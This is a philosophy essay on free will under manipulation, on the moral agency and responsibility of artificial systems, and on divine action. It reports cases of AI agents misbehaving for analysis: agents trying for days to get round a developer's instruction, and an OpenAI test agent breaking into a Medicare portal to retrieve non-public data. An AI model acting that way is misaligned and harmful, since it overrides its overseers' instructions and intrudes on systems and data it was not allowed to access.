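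Alfred Mele's version needs only one case. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, and thirty years later the man, Ernie, does what Diana planned. Nobody interferes with him after the zygote is created. Many people still think that he is not responsible, and if he is not, it is hard to see why anyone else in that universe would be. Theists who believe that God causes even free acts have a related problem.

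Pereboom uses "free will" to mean the control that someone needs to deserve blame or praise just for what they did. List uses it to mean something weaker. He says that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires the ability to think about morality. He could therefore say that Ernie has free will and leave open whether Ernie deserves blame. But Ernie can think about morality as well as anyone, so if Ernie doesn't deserve blame, List's account of responsibility needs a further requirement.

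### Looking for a difference

Compatibilists can reply that manipulated people differ from ordinary people in a relevant way, or that manipulated people are responsible after all. De Marco and Cyr call the first a soft-line reply and the second a hard-line reply.

One suggestion is that the manipulator makes the difference, because Plum and Ernie are carrying out someone else's plan. We can test this by removing the manipulator. In one of De Marco and Cyr's cases, an electromagnetic storm over Natalie's house changes her overnight from a kind woman into someone who calmly decides to kill her neighbour. If she isn't responsible, a manipulator can't be the reason. Pereboom likewise replaces his neuroscientists with a machine that arose by chance.

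Another suggestion is that the change bypassed Natalie's capacity to form and revise her values. A habitual bully who worked for years at becoming crueller used that capacity, so he can be responsible for a killing that she is not responsible for. This seems right, but it doesn't help with Ernie. He formed his values in the usual way, and Diana had finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

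In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that Plum does not even act in the first case. He compares Plum with Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man's weight caused his grip to loosen, but not in the way required for an action. Plum's wish to make up his mind leads to his decision through the intentions of other people, who guarantee the result. Buckareff models this on a story by Christopher Peacocke, in which a scientist reads a man's intentions and then produces the matching movements in him. The man in that story does not seem to be moving his own arm.

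The comparison with Plum is less convincing, because the neuroscientists only make him more selfish and then leave him to reason. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the effect of the neuroscientists' button to that of a bad smell or bad news, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from acting. He accepts that someone under constant manipulation might not be an agent. Buckareff discusses only direct manipulation of this kind, not design from birth.

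Suppose that lightning, rather than Diana, had by pure chance produced exactly the same zygote at the same moment. Ernie would then have had the same thoughts, made the same efforts and done the same things. It is hard to believe that he would have been free if lightning had produced the zygote but not if Diana had. If this difference in origin doesn't matter, he is free in both cases or in neither.

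Michael McKenna takes the hard line by starting from the fourth case. He argues that an open-minded person should not assume that an ordinary man in a deterministic world lacks responsibility. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should not assume it in the first case either. McKenna also points out that some real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, undergo radical changes in values that they didn't plan, and we still hold them responsible. Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should let the first case influence her view of the fourth. But he says his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions is not being irrational. The argument does show that anyone who says an artificial agent isn't free because someone else gave it its goals needs to address Ernie's case too.

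### Training as manipulation

Developers can influence a machine's aims in several ways, and these have different parallels among the human cases.

| Human case | Closest parallel in a machine |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists press a button as Plum begins to reason | Researchers alter a network's internal activity during a run |
| A storm replaces Natalie's values | Developers retrain a finished model to pursue different aims |
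| Diana designs Ernie from the start | Developers choose the data and rewards that give a system its first aims |
| Plum's community brings him up to be selfish | A model learns from text that many people wrote |

Ordinary training is closest to Ernie's case, because a new network has no values to bypass or replace. Retraining is more like Natalie's case, but only if the earlier model had something that counts as values.

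However, Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, while developers don't know this about their agents. OpenAI told its agents to use one particular method, and they spent days trying to get round the instruction. Neither the agents nor anyone else chose that aim. If serving a manipulator's plan is what makes Ernie unfree, then, oddly, the agents were freest where their training had worked least well. For Pereboom this makes no difference, because the causes of their aims were still beyond their control.

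More randomness would not help. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman, Paru, whose values someone has replaced, just as the storm replaced Natalie's, but who lives in a world where chance plays a part. Until the last moment, she might kill one neighbour, kill the other or fall unconscious. That element of chance doesn't seem to make her any more responsible. For the same reason, sampling a language model's words at a higher temperature would not make its goals any more its own.

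On Pereboom's view, a trained system is not free in the sense he means. On Frankfurt's view, it could be free if it had desires and cared which of them moved it. On List's view, its freedom depends only on whether his three conditions best explain what it does now.

### Upbringing, evolution and training

A compatibilist who calls people free and trained machines unfree could say that training differs from the way people get their goals. Evolution gave us our desires for food and company, but nobody intended us to have them. If intention matters, evolution threatens freedom less than training does. But parents also intend to shape their children's values, and most people don't think a strict upbringing makes an adult unfree. Martela compares training to upbringing in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, saying that AI is getting closer to being an adult and that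 developers who instruct it pass on their own moral convictions.

The comparison with upbringing leaves out how people can later revise what they were taught. Someone whose parents taught her to distrust foreigners may work with some, notice that her parents were wrong, and spend years getting rid of the habit. She has to use other values, such as fairness, which she probably also learned from somebody. Even so, the result depends partly on her own thinking, and it lasts. A language-model agent may reconsider an aim during a run, but its conclusion is lost unless someone keeps the record or trains the model on it.

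Developers also keep a kind of control that parents lose. Eddy Nahmias suggested that we judge Plum unfree in the first case partly because we assume that the neuroscientists would have used a stronger dose if he had been kinder. Pereboom removes this assumption by stipulating that their equipment can't deliver any more. Developers aren't limited in this way. If a model has aims they dislike, they can train it further, go back to an earlier version or switch it off, as OpenAI did with its research model. They don't always manage to change it as they wish, but parents can't even try most of these methods.

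### What given goals defeat

A thing can be an agent even if someone else supplied its goals. Pereboom's argument requires Plum to be an agent in all four cases, and Buckareff's objection is about interference with a decision, not where goals come from. Helen Steward holds that determinism rules out agency altogether, but this would apply to people in a deterministic world as much as to machines, regardless of where their goals came from.

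If an agent is unfree because its goals were given to it, then people are unfree too, because nobody chooses their first goals. A child would already need some goal in order to choose one. Pereboom would accept this conclusion, since he thinks that people lack free will and that life without it can still have meaning. But his position does not support the claim that people are free and machines are not.

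A better case for that contrast rests on what an agent can do with its goals once it has them. Most adults can examine their aims, change some of them and keep the changes even if their parents object. Present language-model agents can examine their goals to some extent, but mostly can't change them or keep the changes. This makes them less free than most adults, but only by degree, and the difference could shrink if developers built systems that kept what they learned. The difference also has little to do with who chose the goals. An apprentice who had picked his own trade would be no better off than these agents if his master could erase any unwelcome opinion overnight.

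## Can a machine be held responsible for what it does?

People usually blame someone less for an act that was hard to avoid. A language-model agent that cannot make lasting changes to its aims may therefore deserve less blame than most adults, or none. But a program can do harm without deserving blame. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that some programs are moral agents because they can be sources of good or evil, even without free will, mental states or responsibility.

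The standard account of moral agency, which Himma defends, requires deliberation and responsibility. Brey (2014) also mentions that moral agents are expected to follow moral standards. Floridi and Sanders keep only this expectation, since they think nearly all of a professional code of ethics for computer scientists could apply to programs too.

### Levels of abstraction

Their argument depends on the idea of a level of abstraction, which is a list of the features of a thing that somebody has chosen to observe, together with the values each feature can take. Three people discussing a car might use three such lists. The owner notes whether it has an alarm and where it is kept, a mechanic notes the state of the engine and the paint, and an insurer notes its market value and the price of spare parts. On this view, we can't say whether something is an agent until we have said which list we are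 using. Some answers are still better than others, because some lists explain a thing better than others.

At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

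An agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. Suppose a hospital security camera records two agents, a human being and a program, but the recording doesn't show which is which. Both respond to patients' conditions, make their own decisions and change their methods after successes and failures. One kills a patient and the other cures one. So, the argument goes, if one is a moral agent, the other is too.

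This argument is weak as it stands. A black-and-white photograph doesn't show which of two ties is red, but the ties still differ in colour. The camera may likewise miss whatever makes the human a moral agent, such as an intention to kill. Floridi and Sanders reply that observers have no guaranteed access to intentions, and that intentions matter only later, when we ask whether an agent was responsible. But courts judge intentions every day without such access. Floridi and Sanders are also proposing a new use of "moral agent" when they say that intentions matter only to responsibility, and a critic can reject that use.

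### A program made of matchboxes

The choice of level can determine whether a program is an agent. One example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. The boxes contain coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator throws away the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

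Suppose one box starts with two red beads, two blue and two green, so each move has a one in three chance. Menace draws red and loses, which leaves one red bead out of five. The next time it reaches this position, it draws blue and wins. The box now contains one red bead, five blue and two green, so the chance of blue is now five in eight.

| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
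|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The moves in one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| User | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer | The games, the beads and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

A user who watches hundreds of games finds that Menace has changed how it plays a familiar position. Its rule for choosing moves seems to have changed with experience, so at the user's level Menace is an agent. The designer can see that the rule has stayed the same: draw a bead, then add or remove beads according to the result. Only the number of beads has changed, and that is part of the machine's state, so at the designer's level Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent.

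Floridi and Sanders think the user's level suits modern software, because companies rarely let customers read the code. But if a company published its code, the program would stop being an agent for anyone who read it, even though it behaved exactly as before. People might not count as agents at the designer's level either. If learning consists of changes in the connections between brain cells, and these changes follow fixed laws, then a neuroscientist who could see every connection would find that nobody is adaptable. The criterion therefore seems to depend partly on how much the observer can't see. We may still prefer the user's level for some purposes, but we would need a reason to prefer it when asking who did wrong.

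### Good and bad filters

Unlike Menace, an email filter that learns its user's preferences can cause harm. On this account, people agree on a tolerance for errors, and the filter is a good agent as long as it stays within that tolerance. Suppose it may misplace at most 1 per cent of messages. If it misplaces eight out of 500, or 1.6 per cent, including one that reschedules a hospital appointment, it is a bad agent. If it learns to misplace only three out of 500, it becomes a good one.

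Floridi and Sanders accept that it would be ridiculous to blame the filter. They would modify it, disconnect it or, in the worst case, delete it without a backup. They compare such programs to a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives but treats the search as a game, and to Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother after trying to avoid both. The dog is a source of good and Oedipus a source of evil, but neither is responsible. Floridi and Sanders call such sources "accountable", which is confusing because Himma and many others use the word to mean "responsible". In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders also distinguish the harm that autonomous programs do from moral evil, such as torture, and from natural evil, such as earthquakes.

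There is also a practical reason to treat a program as the source of a harm. Teams write software from parts that other people made, so it may be impossible to find one person who is to blame for a fault. If the program counts as the source, we can at least identify it and correct it. The danger is that people will then stop looking for anyone else who may be responsible.

### Moral entities

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), agrees that computers belong in moral discussion, but denies that they are moral agents. She takes from the theory of action five conditions for behaviour that we can judge morally:

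1. There is an agent with mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause this behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

If a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause the signal, which harms a patient. But according to Johnson, the program does not intend to act, because intending to act arises from freedom, and computers behave from necessity once people have built and deployed them.

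In a later article, Johnson and Keith Miller compare a person and an electric eye that each open a door. Someone watching only the door will see no difference. But the person may have opened it out of kindness, or to get rid of a guest, and could have left it shut, whereas the electric eye opens it for anything that crosses the beam. We can thank the person, but if the automatic door keeps hitting people in wheelchairs, we have to complain to whoever installed the electric eye.

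Computers behave from necessity, as a falling rock does, but Johnson calls them moral entities because people make them for a purpose. When someone acts with a computer, its designer, the computer and its user all contribute, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three. A benefit scorer that adds points for every member of a household may be unfair to large families, even if no official intends this and the scorer has no intentions. She therefore rejects, for this debate, any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, including the user's level, at which Menace counts as an agent.

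Her account works very well for the scorer. It is weaker where it relies on freedom, because compatibilists would deny that behaving from necessity rules freedom out. Unlike an electric eye, a language-model agent may also do things its designers tried to prevent. But worries about the independence of made things are old. *Angels and artifacts* notes that Aquinas discussed whether angels could be moral agents, and that the difficulty was whether they were independent enough of God to make genuine choices.

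### The responsibility gap

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Andreas Matthias had already argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that something like this happens with machines that learn.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker or user of a lawnmower usually can. If it throws stones, either the maker left off a guard or the user removed it. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since. The maker can't predict this behaviour, and the operator may be unable to correct it in time. Blaming either would be unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias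 concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. The programmers can say they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose its targets. The aircraft chose them itself, but nobody can punish it, because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

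The officer's excuse that he couldn't predict what the weapon would do is weak. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market is to blame for doing so, even though he can't predict whom it will bite. An officer who knows that a weapon may kill prisoners is likewise to blame for taking that risk. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for recklessness, not murder, and that the officer escapes even this blame if the weapon had an excellent record and he had good reason to trust it. Nobody would then be to blame, but the same is true when a well-maintained tyre bursts and the car kills a cyclist, and we call that an accident without thinking that there is a gap in our ethics.

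The aircraft seems different from the tyre because it chose its victims. The responsibility gap is troubling only if a machine can be enough of an agent to do wrong but not enough of one to be blamed. Robodebt was not such a machine, and anyone who checked its arithmetic could have foreseen the harm.

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any such gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible process that people can adapt to new technology and extend to machines themselves. This is a good answer to the fear that people won't know how to respond when a machine does harm, since they can demand explanations, repairs and compensation. But Matthias was asking whether anyone would deserve the blame. A practice that always finds someone to hold responsible can still be unfair, as it would be if a village fined its baker after every flood.

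### Is calling something an agent a way of holding it responsible?

Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, thinks we can't ask whether a machine is an agent and only then whether it is responsible, as everyone so far has done. He says that we ascribe agency rather than discover it "out there" in the world, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. He therefore thinks we should ask what reasons we have for wanting artificial systems to be agents, and how they should fit into our lives. Tollon is asking when we should ascribe agency. Timaite and Castelle also think people confer it, but they want to study when people do so in practice.

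The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly proposed in 1949 that saying "he did it" ascribes responsibility rather than describes what happened. Peter Geach objected that we also say things like "if he did it, someone must have paid him", which ascribes responsibility to no one. An engineer can likewise say "if the agent deleted the file, the log will show it" without blaming the agent. The words must therefore describe something, and Hart eventually gave up his view. Tollon also has to explain how spiders and babies can act without being responsible. His proposal is more plausible if he limits it to moral agency.

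Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a reason not to treat language models as responsible. On this view, to make a commitment is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences. A model can produce the words of a promise, but only people judge those words and answer for them. No test of a model's abilities could show that it has a place in such a practice, because having one is not an ability. The Hugging Face agents did press one another to keep promises, so Fenoglio has to explain why that was not such a practice. A reasonable explanation is that an agent there lost little by breaking its word.

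Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place of this kind. The law already gives one to companies, which can make contracts and pay damages. But a company has money to lose. Ordering a language-model agent to pay damages would achieve nothing unless someone had given it money.

### Agents that nobody could wrong

Most beings that can do wrong (moral agents) can also be wronged (which makes them moral patients). Floridi and Sanders take seriously only two possible relations between these classes. Either the classes are the same, or all moral agents are moral patients but some patients, such as animals, are not agents. They set aside the possibility of moral agents that are not patients, because they think such an agent would have to affect the world without ever being affected by it, like Aristotle's God.

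Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that a machine might be an agent of this kind. In their example, a toaster with a warning light isn't a moral agent just because its designers wanted to prevent burns. But if a toaster turned on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people, it would be acting on a moral principle, though in a very narrow field. A machine that could do this in many unfamiliar situations, weighing conflicting principles, might be a moral agent to a limited degree, perhaps without being conscious.

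Formosa and colleagues suggest that being wronged does require consciousness, because a moral patient must be able to recognize that something has helped or frustrated its interests. It need not feel pleasure or pain. A Vulcan without feelings, for example, could still be aware that someone had ruined her plans. An unconscious machine could not be aware of such things, so it might have duties to us even though we had none to it. They offer this only as a possibility, and they deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They also acknowledge that requiring consciousness may cause problems for anyone who thinks we can wrong an ecosystem.

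The comparison with Aristotle's God doesn't count against them. Anyone with the right password can affect a machine by deleting it, but the question is whether deleting it would wrong it. Still, a machine that nobody could wrong would be a poor candidate for punishment, for the reason Sparrow gave. If nothing can be bad for it, deleting it may protect other people but does not punish it for what it did. Someone else would have to provide any compensation.

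### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research Australian medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff began to deal with the email almost 36 hours later.

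OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

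OpenAI's people caused the delay, but the company described the break-in as something its models did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a spokesperson's statement that the models "took actions we did not intend". Yet it was Kwon who apologised. The case counts against Tollon's proposal, because it suggests that people can describe a machine as acting without holding it responsible. He could answer that the statement was loosely worded or partly an excuse.

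OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted this particular break-in. But in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, AI researcher Toby Walsh said the company could easily have stopped such hacks, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. If he is right, OpenAI had enough control over the test to be responsible for the result, and there is no gap of the kind Matthias described.

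Criminal law is more of a problem. In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie points out that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had that intent or knowledge. Hattie thinks this will be very difficult when an agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation from a review of the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government will also consider changing the criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that one option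 is an offence of failing to prevent harm, and that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for this breach. Such an offence could avoid Hattie's difficulty, because it would concern the company's precautions and not its intentions. But Edison (2026), in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, notes that the government has not settled how much a company would have to know. The government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

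Some places already have rules for civil claims. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so manufacturers can owe compensation for some kinds of harm caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Neither law makes the machine liable or requires a court to decide whether it was an agent.

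## What does it mean to say that God acts?

Floridi and Sanders set aside the possibility of a moral agent that affects the world but is never affected by it. Many Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have believed in such an agent. According to classical theism, God has no body or parts, never changes, and needs nothing. Yet believers also say that God made the world, speaks to people and forgives them.

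Ordinary action seems to involve features that classical theists say God lacks: a body, separate mental states, change over time and unmet wants. A woman who posts a letter uses her hand. Her wish to reach a friend is one mental state, and her belief about the postbox's location is another. She decides first and walks there later, and she wouldn't bother if she already had what she wanted. If we take away these features, it isn't obvious what "acts" still describes.

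The American philosopher William Alston, in *Aquinas on Theological Predication*, traces the problem to the fact that we take our words for God from our talk of creatures, especially human beings, although God is supposed to be enormously different from all of them. More abstract words don't help. Alston (1985) points out in *Functionalism and Theological Language* that people who call God the "ground of being" are still using words they learned by talking about other things.

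### Describing only what God has done

One answer is to say what God has done and not what God is. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides gave it in about 1190 in the *Guide for the Perplexed* (English translation, 1904), where he lists five ways of describing something:

1. By its definition, as when we call a human being a living thing that has reason.
2. By part of its definition, as when we say only that human beings are rational.
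3. By a quality, such as being irritable, tall or a carpenter.
4. By a relation, such as being someone's father or business partner.
5. By its actions, as when we say that Zaid made this door.

Maimonides holds that we can't describe God, at least in the strict sense, by a definition, part of a definition, a quality or a relation. A definition would have to mention the causes of God's existence, and there are none. Part of a definition would imply that God has parts, and a quality would be something added to God. Relations hold only between things of the same kind, and he thinks God has nothing in common with anything else. In his view, even "exists" has unrelated meanings when we apply it to God and to creatures.

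The fifth kind is acceptable because it does not describe what the maker is like. Calling Zaid a carpenter credits him with a skill, which is a quality, while saying that he made this door only reports what he did.

A thing can also act in many different ways without having many parts. Fire melts some things and hardens others, and it boils, burns, bleaches and blackens. It does all of this by heat, though someone who knew nothing about fire might suppose that it contained six elements, one for each effect. Maimonides thinks this is even more true of beings with free will, and most of all of God. So we need not suppose that God has one element for knowing, another for willing and a third for exercising power.

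The comparison with fire deals well with the problem of parts. But fire has no purposes, so the comparison can't show that God acts on purpose. To show that, we would have to say something about God's knowledge or will, and Maimonides takes "knowledge" and "will" to express relations between God and creatures that exist only in human thought. We could therefore list everything God has done without learning whether God is an agent in any stricter sense than fire is. And if God really has nothing in common with creatures, God cannot have made the world in the sense in which Zaid made the door.

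### Healthy animals and healthy medicine

Thomas Aquinas thought that such answers left out part of what believers mean. In *The names of God*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae* published online by New Advent, he considers two views. The first, which he attributes to "Rabbi Moses", is that "God lives" means only that God is not like an inanimate thing. The second is that "God is good" means only that God causes goodness. He objects that neither view explains why we apply some words to God and not others. God causes bodies too, so on the second view we might as well say that God is a body. And people who say that God lives surely mean more than that he causes our life or differs from a lifeless object.

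But Aquinas also denies that such words have exactly the same sense for God and for creatures. When we call a man wise, we pick out something distinct from his power and his existence. In God, who has no parts, wisdom, power and existence are not distinct. If the two senses were unrelated, however, nobody could prove anything about God from what we know of creatures, because every proof would use a word that changed its meaning partway through. Aquinas concludes that the words apply by analogy, with different but connected senses. For example, we call an animal healthy, and we also call a medicine healthy because it causes health in the animal.

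Aquinas denies that God is good only in the way that medicine is healthy, which is by causing health without having it. He holds that God causes goodness because he is good, so the word "good" applies to God first and to creatures second. He also distinguishes what a word signifies from how it signifies it. "Stone" signifies something material, so God can be called a stone only metaphorically. "Good" and "living" have no such limit, so what they signify belongs to God literally, even though our way of signifying it comes from creatures.

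By the same reasoning, a believer could say that God literally makes things, while admitting that our idea of making, with its tools and hours of work, comes from people. Aquinas does not provide a way to tell how much of the ordinary meaning remains when the word is applied to God.

### Is God wise or a stone?

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, argued that some words must be univocal, meaning that they apply to God and creatures in the same sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, this is the main difference between him and Aquinas, who agreed with him that nobody can know God's essence in this life.

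In *Philosophical Writings*, Duns Scotus calls a concept univocal if it has enough unity that we contradict ourselves when we affirm and deny it of the same thing, and enough to connect the premises of a valid argument. Someone might argue that whatever acts for a purpose knows something, that God acts for a purpose, and that God therefore knows something. The conclusion follows only if "acts for a purpose" has the same sense in both premises.

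In one of his arguments for univocal concepts, Scotus says that a man can be certain that God is a being and still doubt whether God is finite or infinite. The man can't be both certain and doubtful about one concept, so his concept of a being must be distinct from his concepts of a finite being and an infinite being, and included in both. A critic may say that the man has two concepts so similar that he mistakes them for one. Scotus replies that someone could say the same about "man" as we apply it to Socrates and to Plato, and then nobody could ever show that a word has a single sense.

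Scotus gives another argument, which bears more directly on action. To think about God's will, he says, we take the notion of will we got from creatures, remove the imperfections it has in them, and attribute the rest to God in the highest degree. If God's will fell under a wholly different notion, nothing we know about creatures would support any conclusion about it. We would have no better reason to call God wise than to call him a stone, since we could also invent a special sense of "stone" that fitted him.

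Scotus also reports arguments against his own view. One, in the *Ordinatio*, is that God is uncaused and everything else is caused, and that things on opposite sides of a contradiction can have no univocal term in common. This looks weak, because "guest" applies in the same sense to invited and uninvited guests.

A better reply for a follower of Aquinas is that connected senses are enough for good reasoning. We can infer something about people's health from the fact that their diet is healthy, but only because we know that a healthy diet causes health. To reason about God in the same way, we would have to state how God's knowledge is connected with ours, and Scotus could ask whether the words in that statement have a single sense. The weakness of Scotus's own method is that it works only if something is left of "will" once we have removed the body, the passage of time and the unmet need.

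### Purposes defined by what they do

Alston proposes an account of what is left. He considers a God who is bodiless, timeless and unlimited in every perfection. He doesn't assume that God is absolutely simple, meaning without parts of any kind, because he finds the arguments for that unconvincing. His account therefore helps with three of the four difficulties but not with the problem of parts, which Maimonides and Aquinas still face.

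He starts from the fact that very different things can share an abstract feature. A meeting and a train of thought can both be orderly, although what makes a meeting orderly is nothing like what makes a train of thought orderly.

Next he argues that some concepts pick things out by their function. A loudspeaker is anything whose function is to turn electronic signals into sound, whatever is inside it. Functionalists, as the replies to Searle showed, define beliefs and desires in a similar way, by their causal roles. Alston's argument requires only that such a role be *part* of what we mean by "belief", so it is compatible with the critics' view that belief involves something more.

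A concept of this kind doesn't specify what performs the function. Functionalists have used this to explain how mental words might apply in the same sense to people and computers. Alston mentions that idea without endorsing it and asks whether the same could be true of people and God. He then goes through the differences.

Alston says that the core of our concept of action is bringing about a change in the world by an act of will, a decision or an intention, rather than moving one's body. People bring about such changes by moving their bodies, whereas God, who has no body, would do so directly.

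God is also outside time. Some psychological laws describe a sequence. For instance, a person who thinks about two premises comes to believe what follows from them. Such laws can't apply to a timeless being. But others describe how mental states fit together at one moment, so they don't require time to pass. For example, if someone wants a thing more than anything else, knows that she must do A to get it, and believes that she can do A, then she intends to do A.

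Alston uses "want" for any state that sets a goal, so a being can have wants without needing anything. On this view, much of human psychology has a simpler counterpart in God.

| Human beings | God, on Alston's account |
|---|---|
| Cravings, interests and duties, which can conflict | Recognising that something is good |
| Beliefs, which may be false | Knowledge only |
| Working things out step by step | Knowing everything that follows, without inference |
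| Intentions, which may fail | No gap between intending and doing |

The last step is to find a description that fits both God and people. People tend to do what they recognise as best and to believe what follows from what they know, though not always. God does both without exception, and what is true without exception is also true as a tendency. So we can say of both, in the same sense, that a being that recognises something as good tends to bring it about, unless it recognises something incompatible as better. This is so even if we can form no idea of what it is like to be God.

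Alston claims only that we can construct concepts that apply to both God and people, and leaves open whether our ordinary words already express them. The word "function" still poses a difficulty. We usually find out what a state does by seeing what happens without it. If a man stops believing that it is raining, he leaves his umbrella at home. But a God who must know what is good could never lack that knowledge, so we cannot make this comparison. Alston can reply that the knowledge still has a role, even if the role is hard for us to detect. He then has to explain what it means for God's knowledge to "give rise to" an action when this takes no time and the knowledge could not have been absent.

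In *Can we speak literally of God?*, Levine (1985) responds to an earlier article by Alston, arguing that the title question is really about whether we can know that God exists. These seem to be separate questions, since astronomers once spoke literally about a planet closer to the sun than Mercury, although there was no such planet. In an essay in *Divine and Human Action*, Alston treats even the meanings of particular words as secondary to how much of our thinking about human action we can carry over to God.

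### Limbs and universes

Richard Swinburne thinks we can carry over a good deal from human agency to God. In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), he asks what makes this body mine, and takes five answers from the philosopher Jonathan Harrison. I feel pain when something disturbs it. I feel its inside, such as an empty stomach. I can move its limbs directly. I see the world from where it is. What happens in my body also affects my thinking, as when alcohol makes me see double.

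Swinburne holds that God has no body in the first or last sense, because nothing in the universe hurts him or clouds his thinking. But God can move any part of the universe directly, and he knows what is happening everywhere without relying on light or sound. Swinburne calls this a "limited embodiment" and considers it compatible with the traditional view that God has no body. He thinks this is what Aquinas meant by saying that God is everywhere.

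The key idea is what the philosopher Arthur Danto called a basic action, one we perform without performing another action in order to do it. A woman who signals to a friend does so by raising her arm, but she doesn't do anything else in order to raise it. Her nerves fire and her muscles contract, but these events in her body are not actions she performs. Swinburne's God moves a planet the way she raises her arm, without doing anything else first.

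To show that the idea of an omnipresent spirit makes sense, Swinburne asks you to imagine changing gradually. Drugs and alcohol stop affecting you, and you no longer feel pain. You become aware of what is happening in other people's bodies and in distant places, and you can move anything you choose. You go on thinking, hoping and wanting as before. He concludes that anyone can conceive of becoming such a spirit.

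*Coherence of Theism*, a review in the journal *New Blackfriars*, accepts this way of arguing but doubts that it always works, and gives the spirit as an example. One problem is that the person in the story can still talk and wave their hands, so the story ends with someone who has a body as well as extraordinary powers. Swinburne could add a final stage in which the body disappears, but that is the stage his opponents find unintelligible. Another review, Reading Religion's *The Coherence of Theism*, objects that using only words that make sense isn't enough, since "the largest prime number" is made up of such words and there can be no such number.

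Some Christians would object to an earlier step in Swinburne's argument, where he calls God a person. *Action of God*, also from *New Blackfriars*, argues that this creates a problem for the doctrine of the Trinity. If the Father is God, the Son is God, and God is *a* person, then the Father and the Son seem to be the same person. Even if God were a person, God might not act as human persons do, just as the paper's writer is Welsh, like most people in Swansea, but does not live there.

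### Can anyone act without a body?

Critics have given several reasons for thinking that a bodiless agent is impossible. Paul Edwards argued that words like "want" and "fear" apply only to beings that can show what they want and fear. Someone who wants a thing takes steps to get it, and someone who is afraid sometimes runs away, but a spirit has no body with which to do either.

Swinburne replies that people have many wants they never show, and that a spirit could show what it wanted in other ways. If it wanted to save a man from dying of thirst, it could make rain fall. If it feared that he would choose badly, it could write a warning in the sand. The second reply is better. It is hard to see how we could have learned the word "want" from beings that never acted on their wants, but a spirit that made rain for a thirsty man would be acting on one. An observer would also need a reason to think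 that the spirit had caused the rain.

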